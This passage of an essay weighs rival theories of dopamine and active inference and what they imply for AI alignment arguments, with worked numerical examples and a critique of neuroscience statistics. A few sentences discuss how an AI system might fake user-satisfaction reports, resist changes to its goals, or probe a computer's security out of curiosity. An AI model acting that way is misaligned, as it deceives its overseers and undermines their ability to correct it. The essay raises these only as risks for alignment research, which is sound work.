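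Suppose a woman's cue for cake has an r of 0.3, her cue for finishing a report has an r of 0.4, and neither leads to any later reward. She works on the report. If hunger then raises κ for cake to 2, the cake's pull becomes 0.6 and she goes to the kitchen, although she has learned nothing new. Someone who inferred her learned values from that choice would wrongly rank cake above the report, and would also mispredict what she does after lunch.

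### Which claims depend on which account

The table shows how four claims from the alignment theories fare under four accounts of dopamine.

| Claim | TD error | Retrospective causal signal | Several teaching signals | Incentive salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned values come to approximate future reward | Yes, with enough experience | Roughly | Only where reward errors do the training | Not from moment to moment |
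| Early reward leaves lasting influences tied to context | If the learner avoids later correction | If the learner avoids later correction | Yes, through habit | Yes, but their strength varies |
| Innate circuits set what is rewarding | Yes | Yes | Yes, but reward isn't the only teacher | Yes |
| One number settles conflicts between desires | Possible | Needs a separate mechanism | Needs a separate mechanism | Possible |

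The claim that learned values approximate future reward comes closest to requiring TD. Byrnes uses it when he argues that continued updating will fit an AGI's desires to the mistakes in its reward function. His argument depends on a learning rule that keeps correcting estimates in both directions until they match the reward, but the rule needn't be TD, and dopamine needn't carry the error. Jeong and colleagues report that ANCCR reproduces the classic effects of a reward's size and probability, so an animal that learned this way would also come to favour whatever causes large and likely rewards. But it would no longer follow that the animal learns the discounted sum of future reward, or that the theorems about that sum apply to it.

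If dopamine carries several teaching signals, the claim holds for only part of what a person learns. Suppose a girl's parents make her practise the piano every afternoon. With a step size of 0.5, the action error raises the strength of the habit from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, whether or not she enjoys it. Changing her reward function wouldn't weaken the habit until it changed what she did.

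The girl's habit helps shard theory explain how an early influence can last, which plain TD has trouble explaining. In monkeys, associations in the region that corresponds to the tail of the striatum last more than 100 days without reward. But the habit also changes the theory, because the influence then comes from repetition, and reward matters only if it caused the repetition. A habit of turning left at a tone is also very different from caring about a friend. Shard theory needs much less from dopamine for its basic claim that reward strengthens whatever led to it. ANCCR fits that claim rather well, since it also works backward from a reward to what came before.

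The claim about innate circuits hardly depends on dopamine. All four accounts need something to make sugar matter in the first place, and the evidence for innate circuits comes mostly from experiments on the hypothalamus and brainstem. But sensory and action errors limit what follows from the claim, because innate rewards don't determine everything these signals teach. The correct answer for a sensory error comes from the world, and for an action error it comes from the animal's own behaviour.

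The TD account doesn't establish the last claim. A TD error is a single number, but it corrects estimates after the fact, and settling a conflict requires comparing plans before acting. Byrnes gives this job to the Steering Subsystem, which could produce a single evaluation of each thought even if dopamine carried many different errors. In Greenstreet's model, two systems both influence the action, and the balance between them shifts as their connections change, which is closer to the competing bids of shard theory. Incentive salience would let dopamine tip the balance between two desires, but it doesn't require all desires to go through a single evaluation.

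None of this changes how an AI system learns, because engineers choose its learning rule. The Transmitter's defence of TD points out that TD-Gammon, a program from the 1990s, learned to play backgammon at a human level, and that would still be true if dopamine turned out to signal causes. But people would then be weaker evidence about such programs. A person's refusal to take heroin shows what TD learning can lead to only if TD learning, or something close to it, produced the refusal. Even Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory found the circuit that approximates the TD calculation, says in Mesa's article that not all reward learning depends on TD or even on dopamine.

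### Whether Byrnes predicted the newer findings

In *Dopamine-supervised learning* (2021), Byrnes argued that dopamine does more than signal reward errors. He proposed that parts of the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex contain dozens to hundreds of small predictors. Each would be trained by its own dopamine signal, in the same way as the predictor behind the golfer's flinch. One might learn to trigger salivation before salt reaches the mouth. This idea later became part of his account of thought assessors.

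Byrnes admitted that his case for this in mammals was indirect. His clearest evidence came from a region of the fruit fly's brain called the mushroom body, where output neurons learn from patterns of smell and have their own dopamine signals. One of these outputs makes the fly alert. Each time a smell proves harmless, dopamine weakens that smell's connection to the output, so the output eventually responds only to unfamiliar smells. Byrnes thinks the fly and mammal systems may have a common origin, but the two lineages separated some 700 million years ago.

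The newer findings support Byrnes's general claim that dopamine carries many signals and his suggestion that it affects present choices as well as learning, but they match his specific proposals less well. When a reader brought up the 2017 experiment with neutral cues, Byrnes answered that areas that predict the senses probably don't need dopamine to learn. He suggested that dopamine might instead control learning in areas that make decisions, but he meant dopamine that signals reward errors, and Costa's rats showed dopamine bursts when there was no reward. He also argued that there are too few dopamine neurons to specify everything an animal might sense. That objection still stands if a burst signals only that something unexpected happened, not what it was.

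Action errors are closer to Byrnes's idea, because the action the animal took serves as the right answer. But in his theory the training signals come from innate circuits and indicate what the animal should have done, whereas an action error reinforces whatever it did. He also expected such training for bodily reactions like salivating, not for ordinary movements. He had proposed that dopamine in the tail of the striatum rewards the visual system for drawing attention to danger. The threat responses there are compatible with this, but he didn't predict the signal that Greenstreet and colleagues found.

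The general proposal is too flexible for these results to support it much. Byrnes left open whether each dopamine signal carries an error or the right answer, and even whether more dopamine means "do this" or "don't do this". He once said that almost any correlation between a dopamine neuron and behaviour would probably fit his picture. A reader objected that this is a reason to worry about a theory rather than a point in its favour. Byrnes replied that he had been contrasting his picture with the 1990s theory, which implied one dopamine signal with one job. That is a fair criticism of the older theory, but many theories now allow several signals. Byrnes has also warned that his 2021 account of the anatomy contains important errors.

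His salivation example would make a better test. Researchers could play rats one sound before a sweet liquid and another before a sour one, both of which make them salivate, and record the dopamine that reaches the amygdala. If Byrnes is right, some of that dopamine should change in the same way when either liquid arrives unexpectedly, even though the rats like one and dislike the other. Blocking that part of the dopamine during training should stop the rats from learning to salivate at the sounds, but not from learning which sound to approach. If researchers found no such signal in any of the regions he names, Byrnes would need another explanation of how the thought assessors learn.

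Neither Byrnes nor the shard theorists seem to have published a detailed reply to ANCCR. Byrnes has said that he leaves many of his opinions about dopamine unpublished because they might help people build AGI without helping to make it safe. ANCCR challenges his account more than theirs, because *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, a chapter of his series last revised in July 2024, describes longer-term predictors that learn in nearly the same way as TD. If the brain learns only by looking back from rewards, this part of his account is wrong. He could still explain why a good meal makes someone want to return to the restaurant, since the meal would prompt a search for its cause, but he would need a new explanation of how one prediction corrects another before any food arrives.

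## Active inference: preferences as expected observations

In active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an agent predicts what it will observe and then acts to make the prediction come true. The theory does not use the separate reward that TD learning and ANCCR rely on.

The theory starts from the fact that a living thing can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. A fish spends nearly all its time in water, so being on land is very improbable for it. Surprise measures how improbable an observation is, and is defined as −ln p, where p is the observation's probability. An observation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 has about 2.3. Friston's free energy principle holds that a living thing has to keep its average surprise low.

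*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) points out that an animal can't calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can instead minimize its free energy, which it can calculate and which is never smaller than the surprise. It can do this by changing its predictions to fit what it senses, which is perception, or by acting so that what it senses fits its predictions.

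Friston and colleagues tried this on a standard reinforcement learning problem, in which a car has to park on a hill too steep for its engine and must first back up the opposite hill to gain momentum. A reinforcement learner would get a reward for parking. Their agent instead rode passively through a simulated world where extra forces carried the car to the parking place. After 16 trials, it had learned to expect this motion. They then removed the extra forces and let the agent use the engine. The car no longer moved as the agent expected, so the agent used the engine to make up the difference. It backed the car away from the target, then drove up to it. It also compensated for a simulated wind.

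The agent got no reward, but the researchers still chose its goal by building a training world that always led to the parking place. They also stopped it from learning during the test. Otherwise it might have reduced its errors by learning that the car rolls back down.

A common objection is that such an agent should shut itself in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston and colleagues partly agree, comparing this to going to bed, but reply that an animal can't stay there because it would eventually become dehydrated or run low on blood sugar, and those states are surprising. This reply works only if the animal's model treats dehydration as improbable however often it happens, so something has to keep that expectation fixed.

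### A choice between two barns

In later versions of the theory, the agent has two sets of probabilities. One set contains its predictions about what will happen if it takes a certain action. The other, its prior preferences, represents what it wants to observe. The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write in roughly this form:

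$$G = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(Q(x \mid o)\,\|\,Q(x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the preference cost, which is the average surprise of the predicted observations o under the preferences p̃. The second is the expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects an observation to move its beliefs about x, a hidden fact about the world, from Q(x) to Q(x|o).

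Suppose a mouse's preferences give "fed" a probability of 0.9 and "unfed" 0.1. The surprisal of each outcome, its negative natural log probability, is then about 0.105 for "fed" and 2.303 for "unfed". Searching a familiar barn will feed the mouse with probability 0.8, so the expected surprisal is 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303, or about 0.545. An unfamiliar barn will feed it with probability 0.5, which gives an expected surprisal of about 1.204. If food were all that mattered, the mouse would go to the familiar barn.

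Suppose an owl lives in one of two trees, and the mouse thinks each equally likely. The mouse can find out which by listening from the unfamiliar barn. It doesn't prefer one answer to the other, so the sound doesn't change how well each option fits its preferences. But the probability it gives the correct tree will rise from 0.5 to 1, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.693.

| | Familiar barn | Unfamiliar barn |
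|---|---|---|
| Chance of being fed | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Preference cost | 0.545 | 1.204 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.693 |
| Expected free energy | 0.545 | 0.511 |

The mouse narrowly chooses the unfamiliar barn. Once it knows where the owl lives, it has nothing more to learn there and goes back to the familiar one. If its preferences had been 0.99 and 0.01, the preference penalties would have been 0.929 for the familiar barn and 2.308 for the unfamiliar one, and the mouse would have chosen the familiar barn from the start. The preferences also determine how much food the mouse will give up for information.

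### When the agent also maximizes reward

The preference cost can be rewritten as a reward by setting the reward for an observation to ln p̃(o), which is −0.105 for "fed" and −2.303 for "unfed". Minimizing the preference cost is then the same as maximizing expected reward. Adding 2.303 to both rewards makes them 2.197 and 0 without changing which barn the mouse chooses. Apart from its interest in the owl, this mouse behaves exactly like one that gets a reward for food.

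Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, go in the other direction and turn rewards into preferences:

$$C(s) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(s)\big)$$

C(s) is the preferred probability of state s, R(s) is its reward, and β sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. If being fed has a reward of 1 and being unfed has a reward of 0, a β of about 2.2 gives the mouse's preferences of 0.9 and 0.1. As β grows without limit, the plans with the lowest expected free energy provably also have the highest expected reward. If several plans have the same expected reward, the agent picks one that leaves a wide range of future states possible.

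The proof applies only if the agent already knows how its actions affect the world and which states are rewarding, and infers its current situation exactly. Even then, the standard version of active inference guarantees the best choice only when planning one step ahead, because longer plans also count later actions that the agent would have no reason to take. A recursive version called sophisticated inference, in which the agent expects to keep choosing well, extends this guarantee to any finite number of steps.

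The limit on β matters because a moderate preference can act as a target to match. When the agent can see its state directly, Da Costa and colleagues define expected free energy as the gap between the whole predicted distribution and the preferred one. For a mouse that prefers "fed" at 0.9, a barn that feeds it 90% of the time matches the preference exactly and has an expected free energy of 0. A barn that always feeds it has a higher value, 0.105, so the mouse would choose the less reliable barn. With β at 10, the preferred probability of "fed" is about 0.99995, and the reliable barn has by far the lower expected free energy. Designers would therefore need to consider whether a preference is soft or hard, a distinction made in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025).

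Active inference doesn't remove the problem of a badly chosen reward function. If designers assign a high preferred probability to reports of satisfied users, the system has a reason to fake the reports, just as it would if it were rewarded for them.

### Preferences learned from what is common

The theory differs most from reward learning when the agent also has to learn its preferences. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021), Noor Sajid and colleagues give the agent a small starting count for each kind of observation. The agent adds to a count whenever it makes that observation, and uses each count's share of the total as its preference for that observation.

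Suppose a girl starts with a count of 1 for orange juice and 1 for apple juice. Her parents then serve orange juice eight times and apple juice twice, and each serving adds 1. The counts are now 9 and 3, so her preferences are 0.75 and 0.25. The negative natural logarithm of the preference is 0.288 for orange juice and 1.386 for apple juice. She chooses the drink with the lower value, which is orange juice, although it has never brought her more reward than apple juice.

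In an earlier paper, *Active inference* (2019), Sajid and colleagues also started an agent with equal preferences and let it learn what it preferred. They stress that the agent's learned preferences, not a signal from the environment, determine whether a state is rewarding. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel had already written more bluntly that "rewards are just sensory states that are visited frequently".

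In TD learning, a child comes to value the kitchen because it leads to juice. With the counting rule, she could come to value it just by spending a lot of time there. But by the same rule, a child who is often ill would come to prefer illness. Robinson and Berridge's rats met the salt lever at least 50 times, yet they learned to avoid it. A reasonable reply is that genes fix some preferences in advance, such as not being hungry, and experience can't change them. But these fixed preferences then play the same role as innate drives and closely resemble the set points in homeostatic theories of reward.

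Repetition is a more plausible explanation for habits. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) proposes that an agent acquires habits by observing its own goal-directed behaviour. Greenstreet's mice fit this fairly well, because they had a dopamine signal that strengthened whatever they repeatedly did. But the signal made an action more likely without making it attractive, so it supports learned habits more than learned preferences.

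### Dopamine as confidence in a plan

Active inference also gives dopamine a different role. In 2009, Friston and colleagues suggested that dopamine encodes precision, which is roughly how confident the brain is in a prediction. When they gradually lowered the precision in their simulated car, the agent first rocked back and forth until it had far more momentum than it needed. At lower precision, it repeated the same movements at the bottom of the hill, and finally it stopped trying. They compared this with the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease, in which people have too little dopamine.

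FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2015), in *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*, apply the idea to beliefs about which action to take. In simplified form, the probability of choosing a plan is:

$$P(\text{plan}) \propto \exp(-\omega G)$$

Here ω is the precision. Without the owl, the mouse's two barns have expected free energies of 0.545 and 1.204. With ω at 1, the mouse chooses the familiar barn about 66% of the time. This rises to 93% with ω at 4 and falls to 54% with ω at 0.25. The mouse knows equally well in all three cases which barn is better, but with low precision it hardly acts on that knowledge.

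FitzGerald and colleagues want to explain why losing dopamine often seems to damage performance more than learning. In their simulations, dopamine depletion impaired performance but not learning, and the simulated dopamine activity strongly resembled real recordings from animals learning to act for a reward. Exciting the simulated dopamine neurons also produced learning, so the theory can accommodate the finding that rats learned about a lamp because a laser activated their dopamine neurons. But the simulations only reproduce results already known.

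There is also some human evidence. *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability* links how variable people's choices are to the availability of these receptors in the striatum. But ordinary reinforcement-learning models have a similar setting for how consistently an agent picks its best option, so the link doesn't favour active inference over them.

Greenstreet's experiment is harder for the precision account to explain. If dopamine represents confidence in a plan, extra dopamine should affect the choice the animal is making at that moment, but it changed only later choices. Campbell's circuit is also hard to explain, because the account would have to cover the whole pattern of dopamine activity that TD predicts there. Both experiments cover only part of the striatum. The precision account could still be right about some of what dopamine does, such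 as the way it switches hungry flies' learned food preferences on and off.

### Whether the theory can be wrong

In Byrnes's own account, the cortex also learns by predicting the senses, but he objects to the larger theory in his 2023 post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and says Friston himself agrees. Tautologies can be very useful, as many mathematical theorems are to physicists, but Byrnes says he has never seen the principle make a claim about the brain's algorithms easier to understand.

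Byrnes's example is a thermostat. One can say that it "predicts" a constant temperature and uses the heater to make the prediction come true, but thinking of it as a thermostat makes it easier to work out what happens when the heater can turn on only once an hour. Byrnes also thinks that using "predicts" this way hides an important difference, since the cortex, unlike a thermostat, builds detailed models of the future.

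Defenders reply that the free energy principle and active inference are different. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, from March 2023, treats the principle as a mathematical framework and active inference as a theory inspired by it, with further assumptions about how agents plan. Friston, in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, points out that the founding papers repeatedly use phrases such as "as if". On this reading, a thermostat would behave as if it made predictions, without containing a model of the room.

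This distinction answers the charge of tautology, but it also means that evidence for active inference has to come from experiments. The reply cites DishBrain, in which researchers connected living neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong and reported apparent learning within five minutes. Another forum user asked how the theory helps us understand that experiment. This is a fair question, because a result that the theory inspired may also fit other theories. For a good test, researchers would have to specify an agent's preferences before they watch it act. Otherwise they can explain any choice by picking suitable preferences afterwards, which is also a problem for shard theory.

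Byrnes's most important objection for alignment is that people can want something without expecting it, or vice versa. He also argues that the brain needs different algorithms for the two ways of reducing prediction errors, revising predictions and taking action. When a prediction fails, the brain finds out what the right one was, but when an action fails, it doesn't find out which other action would have worked. In the comments, he adds that keeping desires separate from beliefs protects people from wishful thinking, such as repeatedly opening a wallet in the expectation of finding a lot of cash.

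A defender would answer that "belief" is only a technical term here for a probability distribution, and that a goal is a probability distribution over future observations. In the barn example, the mouse's preferences give being fed a probability of 0.9, while its predictions give it only 0.8 or 0.5, so the mouse can want what it doesn't expect. Byrnes's objection therefore fails against this version. It is much stronger against the parked car example, where the agent had a single set of expectations and might have lost its goal if the researchers had let it keep learning. The objection also applies to the counting rule, which makes the agent want whatever is common.

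But separating the two makes the preferences look very much like a reward function. The reply to Byrnes says that active inference is more general, since it includes some forms of reinforcement learning as special cases. It also concedes that the free energy principle doesn't explain where preferences come from. Reward-based theories share this weakness, because their reward function also has to come from somewhere, but it still undermines the idea that active inference explains goals without assuming any.

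### Where the interest in information comes from

Supporters see the information term as an advantage, because designers of reward-based systems often add curiosity as a separate bonus. Millidge and colleagues dispute this. Ordinary free energy includes a penalty for moving beliefs far from where they started, which helps prevent an agent from reading too much into a single observation. Simply extending this quantity into the future discourages actions that would change the agent's beliefs, so the mouse would have no reason to find out about the owl.

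They show that expected free energy is this extended quantity minus the expected information gain. The interest in information is therefore a separate design choice and doesn't follow from minimizing free energy. They also propose an alternative that starts from the difference between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires, and this version does encourage exploration. The information term may therefore have a good justification, but not the one usually given.

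### Proposals for alignment

In 2018, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit used active inference to question how AI systems could learn human values. His post *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* suggests that the mind contains many subsystems. Each one tracks something, such as hunger or social status, predicts a desirable level for it, and creates a need to act when the actual level differs. Kulveit warns that he has no formal training in neuroscience, and he is more confident in his research questions than in this model.

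If wants and expectations are both predictions, behaviour may not reveal which is which. Kulveit imagines someone who strongly expects to fail and suffer, and acts in ways that make this happen. An AI assistant that inferred her values from her actions might help her fail. Asking her is also risky, because carefully worded questions could give one subsystem more influence over the answer than another. And if much of what she wants depends on what she thinks her friends want, studying her alone could be misleading. Kulveit suggests that researchers try to learn values from small groups of people who interact closely.

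A reader replied that separating beliefs from values is already hard in standard decision theory, and that aligning an AI with many subsystems isn't too difficult if there is a fair way to divide influence among them. The first point is right, so Kulveit's warning doesn't depend on active inference. The second assumes that someone can identify the subsystems, which nobody has done.

AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) discusses a paper by Kulveit that describes language models as "atypical active inference agents". The comparison is natural because these models first learn by predicting text, but predicting the next words is different from acting to make a prediction come true.

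Other proposals would use active inference to build new systems. *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment* (Adam Safron and colleagues, 2022) proposes simulating how a personality forms as an agent repeatedly chooses plans and learns preferences. The agent's choices affect what it observes, which affects what it prefers. A girl who chooses orange juice sees more of it, so her preference grows. Small early differences could then last, as in the example of football and drawing.

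*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes combining active inference with language models, so that the system expresses its beliefs in ordinary language and people can oversee them. This would make mistaken preferences easier to find, provided the written beliefs are the ones that control the system's behaviour. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) proposes a formal map for relating the different ways separate agents represent the world.

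A reader commenting on *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* suggested recording how often people take various actions in some job and what outcomes follow, then training an agent to reproduce both. Designers would then ask the agent for slightly better outcomes with the same frequencies of actions. For example, if human managers satisfy 60% of customers, the agent might aim for 65% without making more phone calls or giving more refunds than they do. This is meant to rule out drastic methods.

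Byrnes likes the aim but sees several obstacles. Many human actions, such as thinking of ideas, don't appear in the data, and an AI system that does original research has to do things people haven't done before. Matching the frequencies of human actions may also be too weak a restriction, since an agent could send as many emails as a human manager but fill them with lies.

### What an AI system would want

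If an AI system's preferences come from what it often observes, it could acquire a goal from its training data even if that goal never brought it reward. Designers would then need to check how common things are in its observations as well as what they reward. The o3 experiments don't test this, because the invented documents gave the models information about what a grader rewards. A better test would repeatedly expose a model to something without giving it that kind of information.

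A second difference is that an active inference system can want a limited amount of something. In Byrnes's example, a system rewarded for increasing a bank balance always has a reason to get more money. An active inference system could instead prefer a balance of about £10,000, and more money would then be as unwelcome as less. This might prevent some extreme behaviour, but the system could still take extreme measures to stop anyone from changing the balance. If its designers made higher balances ever more probable under its preferences, it would behave much like the reward-based system.

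The information term could make a system ask its users more questions, which might help with alignment. But the term rewards learning about a computer's security just as it rewards learning about a user's wishes. Designers of reward-based systems face the same risk if they add a curiosity bonus, though they can remove the bonus without giving up their theory.

Researchers could compare the two accounts by training copies of a simulated agent with the same rewards but different amounts of exposure to a harmless, unrewarded sight, such as a blue wall. They would then let the agents choose where to go in a new environment. The counting rule predicts that the copies that saw the wall more would seek it out, while a system that learned only from reward should have no reason to, as long as the wall never appeared just before a reward.

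## What neuroscience evidence can support in an alignment argument

Getting from a brain experiment to a conclusion about AI takes several steps, and good evidence for one step may be irrelevant to the next. With dopamine, the steps look like this:

| Step | The claim about dopamine | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | Dopamine neurons fire a burst at unexpected juice | The same result in enough animals and in other laboratories |
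| Causal role | The burst makes the animal learn | Experiments that switch the burst on or off, and that also do so at the wrong time as a control |
| Computational interpretation | The burst is a TD error | Situations in which rival theories predict different results |
| Generalization to people | Dopamine does the same when people form desires | Human experiments, preferably ones that change dopamine |
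| Transfer to AI | A system trained by reward will acquire desires in a similar way | A similar learning rule, reward and training, or a direct test on AI systems |

The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. Many laboratories have replicated the dopamine burst, and the laser experiments on rats are good evidence that it can cause learning. Researchers still dispute whether the burst is a TD error, and in 2025 Kahnt and Schoenbaum concluded that dopamine bursts carry information beyond value. The drug studies in people have conflicting results. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that the match between dopamine and prediction errors is strongest in conditioning experiments, so extending it to more complicated human choices is an assumption.

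An argument can be unlikely to hold even when each of its steps is fairly likely. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that they are all true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The conclusion could be more likely than that, because AI systems might acquire desires this way for reasons unrelated to brains.

### Whether the effect is real

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Button, Nosek and colleagues (2013) estimated that the median power across 730 neuroscience studies was 21%, so a typical study would miss a real effect about four times out of five.

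Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* gives the formula:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{(1-\beta)R + \alpha}$$

PPV is the share of statistically significant results that reflect a real effect, 1 − β is the power, and α is the false-positive rate, usually 0.05. R is the odds, before testing, that an effect is real. If one in five tested effects is real, R is 0.25. In that case, 80% of significant results are real at 80% power, about 51% at 21% power, and about 29% at 8% power.

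The real effects also look bigger than they are. *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* explains that a small study can reach significance only when chance exaggerates the effect.

Button's team found a median statistical power of 8% across 461 brain-imaging studies, according to National Geographic. For 40 studies of rats in mazes, median power was between 18 and 31%. A water-maze experiment would need 134 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting the likely effect. Most of the animal experiments that matter for the alignment theories used far fewer. For example, Robinson and Berridge tested 12 rats, and Costa's team had six animals in the group that heard the swapped sounds.

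The salt experiment deserves less doubt than the sound experiment, because nearly all of Robinson and Berridge's rats switched from avoiding the salt lever to approaching it, and a small sample can reliably detect an effect that large. The dopamine response to the swapped sounds was only just significant, so it needs a replication before anyone builds on it. *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* reports that median power across 1,192 articles on cognitive neuroscience was 11% for small effects, 40% for medium ones and 70% for large ones.

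*Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed Button's 730 studies and found that statistical power varied widely between subfields and was particularly low in studies that link single genes to behaviour. The paper argues that a single median can't describe such a mixed group, which is a good reason to check the sample in each experiment instead of distrusting all of neuroscience.

A large sample doesn't help if the result depends on choices in the analysis. In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 research teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses about responses to possible gains and losses. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and on average 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis. In one version of the task, 37% of the teams found that activity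 in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area many researchers associate with value, rose with the possible gain, as one hypothesis predicted.

The teams' underlying maps of brain activity were often more alike than their conclusions, so part of the disagreement came from the different thresholds they used for a positive result. Someone who read only one team's paper would not have known this.

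Animal experiments leave similar choices open. Dabney's and Costa's teams, for example, both had to choose which part of the dopamine response to measure. Their choices may be sensible, but would be more convincing if the teams had published them before collecting the data.

### What a brain part is for

Switching cells on or off can show that they affect behaviour, but it may not show what they do. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a computer chip that engineers understood completely. They simulated the chip running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn.

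Some transistors were essential for only one of the games, such as Donkey Kong. They did simple jobs like helping to add numbers, and it was more or less an accident that only one game failed without them. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly suggest that the parts involved specialise in that one task.

Someone could make the same mistake about a group of cells that makes a mouse groom pups. The cells could control the grooming movements, make the pups smell less threatening, or make caring for them rewarding. Only the last would support a claim about innate drives.

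Jonas and Kording's result casts less doubt on experiments that test a precise theory. Before Campbell's team activated neurons in the nucleus accumbens, the TD equation predicted a burst of dopamine, a dip and a steady level slightly below normal. Finding all three by accident is much less likely than finding that some behaviour changes. The chip may also be a harder case than the hypothalamus, because a chip's transistors are nearly all alike, while hypothalamic cells with different jobs often use different genes.

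### Reading a mental state from brain activity

Many claims about reward in people depend on reverse inference. A researcher sees activity in a brain area that was active during some mental process in earlier studies, and concludes that the same process is happening now. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) gives two examples. In one study, the striatum became active when people punished somebody who had cheated them, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another, a mother rat's striatum was more active when her pups suckled than when she received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

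The strength of the inference depends on how often the area is active when the process isn't happening. Poldrack estimated this for Broca's area, which is known for its role in language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language (166 of 869) and about 8% of the others (199 of 2,353), so activity there was about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it.

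If a researcher starts out 50% confident that a task involves language, seeing activity in Broca's area should raise her confidence to 69%. If she starts at 20%, it should rise to about 36%. Both updates change the odds by a factor of less than three, which by a common convention is weak evidence. Smaller areas give stronger evidence. Activity in a 4-millimetre cube changed the odds by a factor of 4.5, compared with 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube.

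The striatum responds to many things besides reward, including movement, so activity there when someone punishes a cheat is limited evidence that the punisher enjoys it. Anyone using the punishment study to show an innate drive for justice would also have to rule out that people had learned to find punishment rewarding.

Henson (2006) recommends another use of brain data, which he calls forward inference. Researchers find a situation in which two theories predict clearly different patterns of brain activity and see which pattern occurs. He was writing about imaging studies, but the experiment in which Qian's team gave mice extra water with or without a warning follows the same logic. That experiment is better evidence about what dopamine does than another demonstration that dopamine rises when something good happens.

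### When brain data may bear on what people value

Economists face a similar problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They usually assume that people choose what is good for them, but a smoker who wants to quit may not. Zhu, a student at University College London writing in a peer-reviewed journal, asks when brain data can help to identify such mistakes, and sets four conditions:

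- The measurement must really track a quantity in a model of how people decide.
- The data must be able to separate that model from its rivals, or the researcher must admit that they can't.
- The researcher must say what counts as being better off, and defend it.
- Any policy based on the data must use them fairly and practically.

One of the models in the article treats a person as a mixture of two selves:

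$$U = \lambda u_{\text{long}} + (1-\lambda)u_{\text{short}}$$

Suppose a cigarette is worth −4 to a woman in the long run and +6 in the short run. The utility she acts on, U, is a weighted average of the two, with weight λ on the long-run value and 1 − λ on the short-run value. When λ is 0.7, U is −1 and she doesn't smoke. The smell of smoke then lowers λ to 0.3, which raises U to +3, and she smokes.

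A rival theory, rational addiction, holds that smokers who say they want to quit are following a consistent plan and making no mistake. Both theories can predict the same smoking, the same response to an expected price rise and the same stated wish to quit. Zhu proves that brain data could still distinguish two such theories if they predict different brain signals for the same choices. The proof requires researchers to specify in advance how brain signals relate to the quantities in the models, and Zhu finds that existing studies of adolescent smokers don't meet its conditions.

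Zhu also proves that no data of this kind can settle what counts as being better off. If a landlord gets rid of the smell and the woman doesn't smoke, she is better off by 4 on the long-run measure and worse off by 6 on the short-run one. Her choices and brain signals are the same whichever measure an economist prefers, because the measure plays no part in producing them. The proof is rather simple, but it matters because researchers often call one brain pattern a person's "true" preference without arguing for a measure. Once somebody has argued for one, brain data become useful and could show, for example, when λ falls.

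The UK's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which bans tobacco sales to people born after a certain date, shows that a policy may need little neuroscience data. The government's appraisal used no brain measurements and cited a single neuroscience review. Zhu thinks measurements could have helped test the model of addiction behind the ban, but couldn't have settled whether health was the right goal or whether dividing people by date of birth was fair.

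Alignment researchers who want an AI system to learn human values from brain data would have to meet the same standard. A system that increased activity in its users' striatum might give them short-run rewards they later regret. Zhu makes the same point about the reward signal inside an AI system. That signal is a number in a computation, and treating it as what is good for the user requires a separate argument.

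Zhu goes too far, though, in claiming that the measurement problem has no counterpart in AI. Programmers can read the reward exactly, but they can't yet tell what values a system has learned. The disputed "dopamine neurons" in language models show that researchers can misinterpret a network even with access to every number in it.

### Where the desire for justice comes from

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes claims that all human motivation, with "no exceptions", comes ultimately from the hypothalamus and brainstem. His hardest case is a hunger striker. He thinks her appetite and her desire for freedom both come from innate drives, which compete, whereas most people would say that only her appetite is innate and that her desire for freedom comes from something higher. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he says a senior AI safety funder confidently told him that desires for things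 like friendship and justice come purely from "reason", and he gives three arguments against this.

The first is about MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by planning with a learned model. Byrnes says that if its reward were always 0, it would produce random outputs forever and would never start fighting for justice. This is plausible, but it supports the claim about people only if human motives come from a similar algorithm, which somebody who believes in "reason" would deny.

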